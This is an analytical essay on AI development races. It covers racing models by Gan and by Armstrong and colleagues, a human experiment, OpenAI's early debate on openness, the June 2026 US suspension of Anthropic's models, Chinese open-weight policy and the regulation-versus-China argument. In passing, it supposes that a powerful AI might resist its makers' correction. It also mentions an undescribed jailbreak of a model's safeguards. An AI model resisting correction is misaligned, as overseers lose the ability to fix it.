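Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% for three racing laboratories as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which describes them as judgments. He also takes from the scenario the number of companies and the estimate that strict government limits on risk would reduce the 75% to about 40%. He uses that estimate to work out how much safety research helps. He assumes that racing laboratories use half their compute for capability research, then adjusts the reward for arriving early until the laboratories in the model choose to do so. With the resulting value, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. The model adds the comparison with other arrangements, such as the 69 months under a common rule.

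Racing laboratories go faster than a common rule would allow because each wants to win a commercial prize and ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. Suppose one of three laboratories is deciding whether to take a month longer. Waiting would lower its expected payoff by 0.25% because its money would arrive later, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning would get worse. Its slower research would improve everyone's chance of avoiding a catastrophe, but only by a third as much as if all three waited. It therefore accepts the delay only if a month's wait by all three would improve that chance by a little over 8%, for example from 25% to about 27%. Under a common rule, all three wait and nobody's odds of winning change, so an improvement of 0.25% is enough to justify the delay.

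In general, *N* racing laboratories stop slowing down where

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *V* is the reduction in danger from one more month of delay, added up over the whole takeoff period. The monthly discount rate is *r*, *π* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain, and *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds. Gan's values are *N* = 3, *r* = 0.0025, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, which give 0.0825. Under a common rule, the condition is *V* = *r*.

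The two incentives strengthen each other, so their separate effects depend on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule if it is done first, but only 39% if it is done second.

All this assumes the technology is very dangerous. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The contest then explains less than half of the gap, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. If the starting chance is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no reward for arriving early makes the laboratories settle on the assumed half of their compute.

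The figure of 69 months also warrants some scepticism. A research share of 0.06% is almost a complete halt, and the model understates the losses from a halt because it leaves out both the laboratories' income from customers and the public's gains from better AI. A rule that could add at most a year would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### One careful laboratory and a voluntary accord

If a single laboratory cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three. A milder cut, to 10%, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 68%. The laboratory that holds back also gives up much of its chance at the prize. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last in the model, because each would gain by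 speeding up again.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. He concludes that the accord won't slow the race, since each laboratory still gains as much from going faster as it did before. The audits could still reduce the danger if they led laboratories to do more safety research. If every laboratory spent 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond to the added safety by racing harder and putting all their remaining compute into capability research. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

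These figures describe the effect of more safety research, and Gan doesn't claim the accord will lead to that research. His model also can't show how well the audits would work. An audit that led a company to withhold a dangerous system might achieve more than the model accounts for.

### Why the two models disagree about openness

Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the pace of a common rule if every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings. They would all work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and speed would no longer help to win the prize. More research by Alder would also bring forward everyone's arrival and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion. Alder would therefore weigh the full danger against the value of arriving earlier, which is the same trade-off behind a common rule.

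In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, complete sharing has the worst possible result. It makes the teams equal, so no team has a lead and the winner takes no precautions.

The main reason for the disagreement is that sharing stops in one model and continues in the other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, sharing can make the teams equal at the start, but they finish the AI separately. A team can then get ahead only by taking fewer precautions, and it keeps the advantage. In Gan's model, Birch immediately gets anything Alder discovers by cutting corners, so Alder gains no lead over Birch.

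The models also differ in what developers can choose. Gan's laboratories can change their speed but not their spending on safety, so none of them can win by skipping tests. The teams in the older model can change only their precautions. Real developers can change both, and even if they shared all their research, one might still release a product first by testing it less. Gan's laboratories also start level, so there is no lead for openness to erase. In the older model, the leader's caution depends on its lead.

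Developers practise partial openness. In the older model, any sharing that shrinks the lead makes the winner less safe unless enmity falls at least as fast. In Gan's model, a laboratory that publishes after a delay keeps its head start for the length of the delay, which brings back part of the contest. By his formula, a one-month head start multiplies the odds of winning against a rival by 1.08, and a six-month head start by about 1.6. Keeping research private has a similar effect, and foreign rivals can use published findings without publishing their own. Gan names these problems but doesn't calculate how fast laboratories would go under partial openness, so his model doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain.

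Releasing the weights of a finished AI system falls well short of what Gan describes, because its developer can keep the discoveries behind it private and the race continues. The older model probably describes such a release better. Gan's result supports requiring all developers to publish everything at once, a far more drastic step than today's open-weight releases. That would also give criminals the same knowledge, and neither model includes misuse among the dangers.

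### An experiment with human players

Both models assume that developers calculate their best choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

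The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split them. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser kept the points from the individual rounds and faced no risk of a setback.

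Before collecting data, the researchers registered their hypotheses. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and each person's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. People chose Unsafe about equally often at both risk levels. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe more often than either other group.

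The rules of the game may explain part of the null result. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 9 points and half the prize, or 59 points. If one player chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of a setback is only 10%, and the expected payoff rises to about 99 points. With a maximum of 60%, it is about 103. A single unsafe choice was therefore very attractive, and almost equally so in both groups.

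The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 172 pairs. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival did. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads, but some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. When the researchers accounted for these differences, the association was weaker and just missed statistical significance.

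The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, though this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and don't show that one choice caused the next.

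The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival and no comparison group played alone or without a prize for being first. The game also left out the danger that matters most in the dispute over AI, which is that loss of control could hurt the losers and people who never entered the race. In the game, a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk. Participants might have been more careful if their choices had endangered others, or less careful if others had borne most of the harm. They also had nothing to share, so the experiment didn't test whether openness makes a race safer.

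Language models are not an easy source of more evidence. For *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had several models play the same game. Models that could recall the rules sometimes lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, and describing the game differently could change their choices.

Laboratories and states differ from the participants in ways that could make them more or less careful. A laboratory has investors who want it to win, but also staff who may object and regulators who may intervene. It also doesn't know the probability of a disaster, which participants could work out from the rules. After every round, participants saw what their rival had done, whereas a government that suspects another country of cutting corners may have to act on that suspicion without ever finding out whether it was right.

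## Sharing early and restraining later

The formal models of a race mostly treat openness as a policy that never changes, but a developer can share its work for years and then stop. Some people recommend sharing AI while it is weak and can do little damage, then restraining it once it is powerful and somebody has a lead that gives them time to be cautious. OpenAI's founders held a version of this view before their company was a month old, and a lawsuit between two of them later made their emails about it public.

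### The dispute of 2015 and 2016

Six days after the founders announced OpenAI, Scott Alexander objected to their plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He imagined a race between two developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape human control, and will test it for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving that team enough of a lead to test properly. If Dr. Good publishes the research, that lead disappears. Dr. Amoral downloads it and switches the system on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless developer in the world determines how soon the AI is switched on.

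This argument assumes that AI might improve very suddenly, which Alexander and others call a hard takeoff. His example is a system that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has solved one of the great open problems in mathematics by 1 February. The argument also assumes that powerful AI would be hard to control. If Google Maps directed drivers over a cliff, Google would correct the program, but a system more capable than its makers might resist correction. Alexander agreed that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness helps by stopping anyone from gaining too much power through owning the only AI.

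He didn't think the benefit of publishing the research was worth the risk. Governments can break up a company that grows too powerful, and Apple and Google had outcompeted Microsoft even though Windows was almost everywhere. An AI that could defeat a government before anyone noticed would be more worrying. But such an AI would have to improve very suddenly, and publishing is most dangerous when AI can improve that fast.

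In public, OpenAI's founders argued that having many AIs would provide safety. Altman said in an interview, which Alexander quotes, that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor. In private, the founders were more guarded. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, on 2 January 2016 somebody sent co-founder Elon Musk a link to Alexander's essay, which Musk forwarded to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they came closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed, replying "Yup" five minutes later.

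The founders had considered withholding some technology before Alexander wrote his essay. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer to a magazine's question about whether OpenAI gave away all its research. He wrote that doing so was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI made the policy public in its 2018 Charter, where it said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

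Sutskever also gave a reason for openness unrelated to safety. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted his email in its public reply to Musk's lawsuit, but ended the quotation in the main text just before that remark.

Alexander has since explained in Astral Codex Ten that he was thinking of algorithms that could leak, not of compute. Sutskever made a similar mistake when he told Musk in February 2016 that AI needed powerful ideas from top people more than it needed large computing clusters, though the clusters were useful. Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. OpenAI came to the same view early in 2017.

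The need for compute weakens Alexander's objection, but the objection still applies to the competitors that matter most in a race, because a rich company or a government may have the chips and lack the ideas. Sutskever's summary of the essay had already described the dangerous person as someone unscrupulous with "access to overwhelming amount of hardware".

### The argument for changing course

OpenAI's founders never set out their reasoning step by step, but a policy of sharing early and restraining later needs four premises:

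1. Sharing AI while it is weak does little harm.
2. The leader will recognise when AI has become too dangerous to share.
3. Restraint still works at that point.
4. The lead is long enough to pay for safety work.

Nobody can do much damage with a weak AI system, but people can use the ideas behind it to build a strong one, so sharing early can still be risky. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay critical of the company, argues that OpenAI's publications made it easier to create close competitors to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and that some of these competitors might care less about safety. It is also hard to know in advance which ideas will matter. Webster gives the example of a 2017 Google paper that led to today's large language models. Chinese officials issued a national AI plan days after its publication, and had no way of telling how important the paper would become.

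Most readers of that paper couldn't afford to build a frontier model, as defenders of early sharing can point out, but it did help the few companies that could. Early sharing probably does little direct harm and increases the number of serious competitors later. Whether people welcome those competitors depends on whether they mainly fear a monopoly or a race.

To stop sharing in time, the leader needs a test for when a technology has become too dangerous. Neither Altman's proposed bylaw nor Brockman's answer included one. In a hard takeoff, a developer might not get a warning early enough to act on it. Progress so far has been slower than in Alexander's example, and developers have sometimes recognised a danger in advance. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security holes, and gave it only to selected organisations.

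But informed people can examine the same finished model and disagree about how dangerous it is, as Anthropic and the US government did two months later. The leader's judgment may also be biased. A developer can charge for models it keeps closed, so it has a financial reason to be quick to decide that a model is too dangerous to give away and slow to decide that it is too dangerous to sell.

Restraint can mean keeping the technology secret or not building it yet. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to share less as it came closer to building AI, while Alexander's Dr. Good waits until the tests are done to build the final system. Secrecy may keep a discovery from a careless rival, but it doesn't prevent an accident in the leader's own laboratory. It also can't undo earlier sharing, and employees who know the unpublished parts can move to a competitor.

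Secrecy can still help if frontier developers keep needing new methods, because old publications then become less useful. The record of open-weight models partly supports this. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that the best of them have been about six months behind the closed frontier for several years. Withholding a model seems to delay others by some months, since the gap should have closed if withholding achieved nothing and grown much larger if it were a lasting barrier.

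Sharing early conflicts with restraining later, because a leader that shares its best work early will have less of a lead to give up when restraint is needed. OpenAI could avoid this problem in 2015 because it was a newcomer with no lead to lose, and it hoped that openness would attract the researchers it needed. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company already in front. Such a company can keep its newest work private and share work that is a generation old, which preserves more of its lead but gives the public less.

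The time a leader needs depends on how much safety work can begin before the final system exists. Alexander thinks six months would be valuable. If closed developers had learned to control their own models, he argues, they could use those models for six months to warn people and help them prepare before an equally capable open model appeared. He adds that nobody yet knows how to control such models reliably, so the six months would have to cover both solving that problem and preparing.

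### Whether views on sharing follow rank

If developers and governments accept these premises, they should become less open as AI becomes more dangerous. A more cynical explanation is that their views on openness depend on their position in the race. A company that is behind has little to give away and much to gain from openness, but once it moves ahead, it finds reasons to stop sharing. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a developer that is catching up with the leaders is also building more dangerous models.

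OpenAI's history fits the cynical explanation quite well. In 2015 it was a newcomer, and the founding statement reproduced by Conn encouraged researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. It now keeps its strongest models closed. The founders also cared about rank early on, as Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. But they discussed becoming less open before OpenAI had anything worth hiding, so rank may have affected when OpenAI closed its models but doesn't explain why the founders planned to.

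OpenAI's need for money explains the change at least as well. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that building AGI would cost billions of dollars a year. In total, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. According to the Fletcher School, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and promised Microsoft part of its future profits. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, and by 2024 it had invested more than $13 billion in total. A company that owes its investors a return can't easily give its main product away. Since safety, competitive rank and money all pushed OpenAI towards secrecy over the same years, we can't tell from its history alone which mattered most.

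Meta's position is harder to explain by its rank in the race alone. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an open letter in favour of open-source AI, noting that Meta's business was not selling access to models. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing safety concerns raised by superintelligence. Meta's models trailed the best closed ones by then, so its rank alone should have made him more favourable to openness. Meta was also spending far more on AI and may have wanted to keep the option of charging for it. It then signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights.

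### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's dispute with Anthropic in June 2026 is a test case for countries. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic meant for selected organisations, is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees.

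The order was meant to deny both models to foreigners. Anthropic could not reliably screen its users by nationality, as Tech Policy Press explains, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than at chips or other hardware.

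The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Its staff watched a demonstration of the technique, which uncovered a few minor, known security flaws. They found that other public models could discover the same flaws without a jailbreak.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. It had let some US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 the week before. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), neither side described the technical changes behind the decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much safer the models became.

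The order fits the theory about rank, which predicts that a leading country will restrict foreign access to its best models. But the United States was ahead both before the order and when it lifted the controls 18 days later, so rank can't explain why the policy changed twice. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that approving Fable 5 would strengthen American leadership in AI, which means a wish to stay ahead can evidently justify releasing a model as well as withholding it.

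Politics may have played a part. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. That dispute can't be the whole explanation, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed but warned that such oversight shouldn't become the long-term default.

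Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for giving the government the power to block models with unacceptable risks, but it objected when the government blocked Anthropic's own. The two positions are compatible, since Anthropic argued that one narrow jailbreak was too little evidence for recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. A critic might still observe that the company opposed the use of this power when it cost the company money.

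### China's support for open weights

Chinese developers have been behind and have released their models openly, as the theory about rank predicts. Webster gives several other reasons for their openness. China is short of advanced chips, so its companies struggle to serve all their users while training new models. If a company releases the weights, customers can run the model on their own chips. Open release also attracts investors and skilled staff, brings business to Chinese cloud services, and puts pressure on American companies' high prices.

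The Chinese government gains influence abroad as well. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* points out that open-weight models can spread without an export licence. Other countries build on these models. The Japanese company Rakuten based its largest model on DeepSeek V3, with partial funding from a Japanese government programme. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is based on Alibaba's Qwen.

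As Chinese models have improved, China has shown signs of limiting how they are shared. Its planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and its standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release open models and how others reuse them. The October draft on technology exports goes further. In July, Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy, as saying that China might find open models too dangerous to release once their cyber and biological risks approach those of Mythos.

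Witzke's prediction and one of Webster's are about danger rather than rank. Webster doubts that Beijing will restrict open weights for fear of dissidents, because it already monitors the internet closely and the most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests are more likely to lead it to do so.

The release of Kimi K3 is also evidence against the theory that Chinese companies or the government will close models as soon as they reach the front. Moonshot AI released this open-weight model on 16 July 2026. The Wire China reports that within a day it had overtaken Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding, which no Chinese model had done before. Under that theory, it was an obvious model to hold back. Webster infers that officials didn't consider its release an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped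 it. But first place on one leaderboard isn't overall leadership, so the release doesn't show whether China would keep sharing its models if it led overall.

### How long the lead is

Researchers usually measure a lead as the time between the leader first reaching a score on some test and the follower releasing a model with the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to a widely used index of general ability. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

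Fable 5 scored 60 on the same index, so the 3.4-month figure measures how long GLM-5.2 took to reach a level that closed models had already passed. It doesn't measure how long an open model will take to get from 51 to 60. If the leader has just made a large jump, its lead measured this way will look short until followers try to repeat the jump.

Three organisations have published the most cited estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a single Chinese model. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured models' skill at cyber tasks.

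| Source | What it measured | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Best open-weight models against best closed models, general ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same comparison, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the frontier, a set of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

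The estimates differ partly because they compare different models. Epoch follows the best open-weight models from any company. CAISI's eight-month estimate is for a single model, so it doesn't cover later Chinese releases such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

The measured lag also depends on the test, because a model can be close to the frontier at one task and far behind at another. On a test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly to measure visual and spatial reasoning, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months, compared with four for general ability. At front-end coding, by contrast, Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 less than six weeks after Fable 5's release. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the newest open models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. For a customer who needs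 only those tasks, the lag may already be close to zero.

The leader's measured lead can vary by months depending on the date of the measurement. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months, and each new model matches what the leader had three months earlier. The lag is three months on release day. It then grows by a day every day, because the follower still has the same model, and reaches seven months just before the next release. Someone who measures only on release days will therefore find a lead of three months, although the average over the year is five.

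These estimates also depend on models that outsiders can test. Selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview about two months before the public had access to Fable 5, so comparing public models could understate Anthropic's lead by about two months. Anthropic presumably had Mythos Preview for some time before sharing it.

A leading company considering a pause most needs to know its lead over the next developer that would carry on without it, and none of the four figures in the table measures this. That developer may well be another American company with a closed model. OpenAI was launching GPT-5.6 within three weeks of Fable 5's release. Release dates don't prove that two models are equally good, but they suggest that the lead between the top companies is much shorter than their lead over open-weight or Chinese models. The United States could therefore have an eight-month lead while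 none of its companies feels able to pause for one month.

### Whether developers spend a lead on safety

Anthropic used some of its lead to be cautious in the spring of 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026), the company announced that Mythos had found thousands of software vulnerabilities and limited the model to about 200 organisations. This gave defenders a head start on fixing them. Anthropic says its staff, outside firms and the US and UK governments spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. A well-known figure on X claimed to have defeated them the day after the release.

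Anthropic waited about two months after Mythos Preview to release Fable 5, which is about half of the four-month lead that Epoch measured. It used its lead to release its technology more slowly, which protects against misuse, but it kept developing during those months and had a more capable Mythos model by June. Alexander's Dr. Good would have used the lead to stop building.

Governments can also use a lead to negotiate safety rules. According to Axios, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC in May 2026 that the United States and China would set up a protocol for AI safety. He said this was possible only because the United States was ahead, since in his view a lead gives a country enough confidence to negotiate. But China might see less reason to accept rules while it is behind, especially rules that would keep it there.

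Companies have made their promises of caution depend on what their rivals do. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said the clause showed that OpenAI's promises could change.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous models. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

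A reasonable defence of the change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, a less careful one is more likely to build the most powerful AI. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint still makes a catastrophe less likely, but the model leaves out the possibility that the winner will be more reckless than the laboratory that stopped.

The new condition also makes Anthropic's caution depend on the size of its lead, which nobody measures well. Estimates of the lead over Chinese and open-weight models range from about three to eight months, and the lead over other American companies could be a few weeks. Because the estimates vary, a company under commercial pressure can choose the one that suits it.

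The difficulty grows if several developers adopt the same rule. Suppose Alder and Birch each promise to pause when their safeguards are inadequate, but only if they are well ahead. Alder would then have to pause if it led by a year, but neither would have to if they were level, even though the formula linking lead and safety predicts the fewest precautions in a level race.

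## The argument that regulation would hand the lead to China

US officials often reason about China the way Alder and Birch reason about each other. They argue that strict AI rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, so the United States would lose its lead and gain little safety.

### Who makes the argument

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, wrote in an essay opposing safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". David Sacks, a technology investor who became the White House's AI adviser, defended Trump's January 2025 decision to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes both men.

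Trump made the argument more briefly in September 2026, when he told reporters, a day after Amodei called for a slower pace, that "whoever wins AI wins". PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics. On 8 November, days after his party lost both houses of Congress, he gave an interview listed in CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", but that he didn't want regulations to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. He also said in the interview that China has no guardrails, a remark that Financial Express used as the title of *'China has no guardrails'*.

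Trump's objection, then, is to rules that would make the United States lose its lead, and he may accept others. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, had said in September that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

Some people who favour regulation accept part of the argument. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries, as Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri wrote the essay to refute the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the race.

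The full argument against a proposed US rule has four premises:

1. The United States and China are after the same prize.
2. The rule would slow US developers.
3. It would not slow Chinese developers as much.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the rule would prevent.

The conclusion also depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delays. Suppose the United States leads by *L* months, and a rule delays American developers by *d* months and Chinese developers by *c* months. The new lead is *L* − *d* + *c*. If the lead is six months and the rule delays American developers by one month and Chinese developers not at all, the lead shrinks to five months. China takes the lead only if *d* − *c* is greater than *L*. Shrinking the lead still matters, because it leaves the leader less time for caution, but it is much easier to show that a rule would shrink the lead than to show that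 it would hand the lead to China.

### Whether China wants the same prize

China's leaders want their country to be strong in AI. In 2017 the government set a goal of becoming a world leader in the field by 2030. A year later, Abiri writes, Xi urged senior Communist Party officials to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. But people in Washington have often seen the competition more narrowly, as a race to build AGI. According to Transformer, influential people around the Biden administration expected that AGI might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whichever country built it first.

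China's published plans contain little about AGI. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, doesn't mention it. The initiative aims to put AI to use across industries, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but only says that China will "explore" paths for developing it. China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which all spread widely and gave no country permanent control.

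A published plan is limited evidence because a government can leave out its most important aims. The Chinese government's use of its chips is better evidence. Transformer reports no concerted attempt to gather the country's compute in one place, as a serious state effort to build AGI by the American method would require.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than the plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer answers that they invest a fraction of what Western laboratories do. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But lower investment does not always mean worse results. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 at front-end coding in July 2026. A company can also reach dangerous capabilities without aiming for AGI,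 because the general models that a factory or software firm wants to buy are largely the same ones that could help a hacker.

Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Several prominent scientists, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. If they persuade Chinese developers to focus on robots, the two countries could both be seeking AGI without competing to build the same kind of system.

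The Trump administration is divided about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction". Sacks describes winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. The two governments are clearly competing over whose technology the world uses. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi has offered to help developing countries with AI and has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, as an alternative to expensive Western systems.

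But a contest for customers is closer to ordinary competition than to a race. The country in second place can still sell its AI, and a customer who picks a Chinese model this year can switch to an American one next year. A delay of a few weeks would mean some lost sales and little else. The argument's urgency comes from the idea that whoever builds AGI first wins permanently, but the best evidence that the two countries are pursuing the same prize is about markets.

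### What rules cost developers

Some rules barely affect how fast a company can develop AI, and others exist to slow it down.

| Kind of rule | Example | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audit duties | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Very little, though it takes staff time |
| Rules for particular uses | Illinois' law on AI in hiring | Some sales |
| Limits on release | China's security assessment for public chatbots | Sales, and the income from them |
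| Caps on training | The common limit on research in Gan's model | Development itself |

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model, and neither limits how much compute they may use. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, and requires them to disclose when they use it in hiring. That law may affect what employers buy, but it has little effect on the training of frontier models.

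Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed New York's law and asked for a single federal standard. Their support suggests that they didn't expect the laws to slow them much, though they may also have hoped to avoid stricter ones. Large companies sometimes support a rule because it hurts small competitors more. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Anthropic's endorsement is hard to explain that way.

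If complying with a reporting law took up 1% of a developer's research effort, which is probably an overestimate for a company with thousands of employees, a year's research would take less than four days longer. Even if Chinese developers had no such duty, a six-month lead over them would take more than 40 years to disappear at that rate.

There are few direct measurements of the burden AI rules impose. Abiri argues that good rules can speed up innovation, but some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He reports that 67% of the companies in a pilot of a US government framework for managing AI risks said it streamlined their internal reviews. But the framework is voluntary, and the figure reflects the companies' opinions, not how long their work took. He also cites British financial firms that tested new products under a regulator's supervision and raised 15% more funding. That is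 evidence of investors' confidence, but it doesn't show that the firms worked any faster.

His figures on medicines are more useful, partly because they support both sides of the argument. The US drug regulator took a median of 26.6 months to approve a drug before 1992 and 9.9 months by 2012. Companies still needed its approval in 2012, so much of the earlier delay evidently came from the way the agency worked. But 9.9 months is longer than the usual estimates of the American lead over China. If AI developers had to wait that long for permission to release each model, the delay would be a serious problem even under a well-run agency.

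China's mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by roughly six months. Abiri writes that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once companies had standardised their documentation. The first company to go through a new procedure may therefore lose far more time than those that follow, so an estimate based only on ERNIE Bot would greatly overstate the later delays.

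The US government has also kept a model off the market, although the administration usually argues against restricting American companies. Its June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for 18 days, but didn't stop the company from training its next model.

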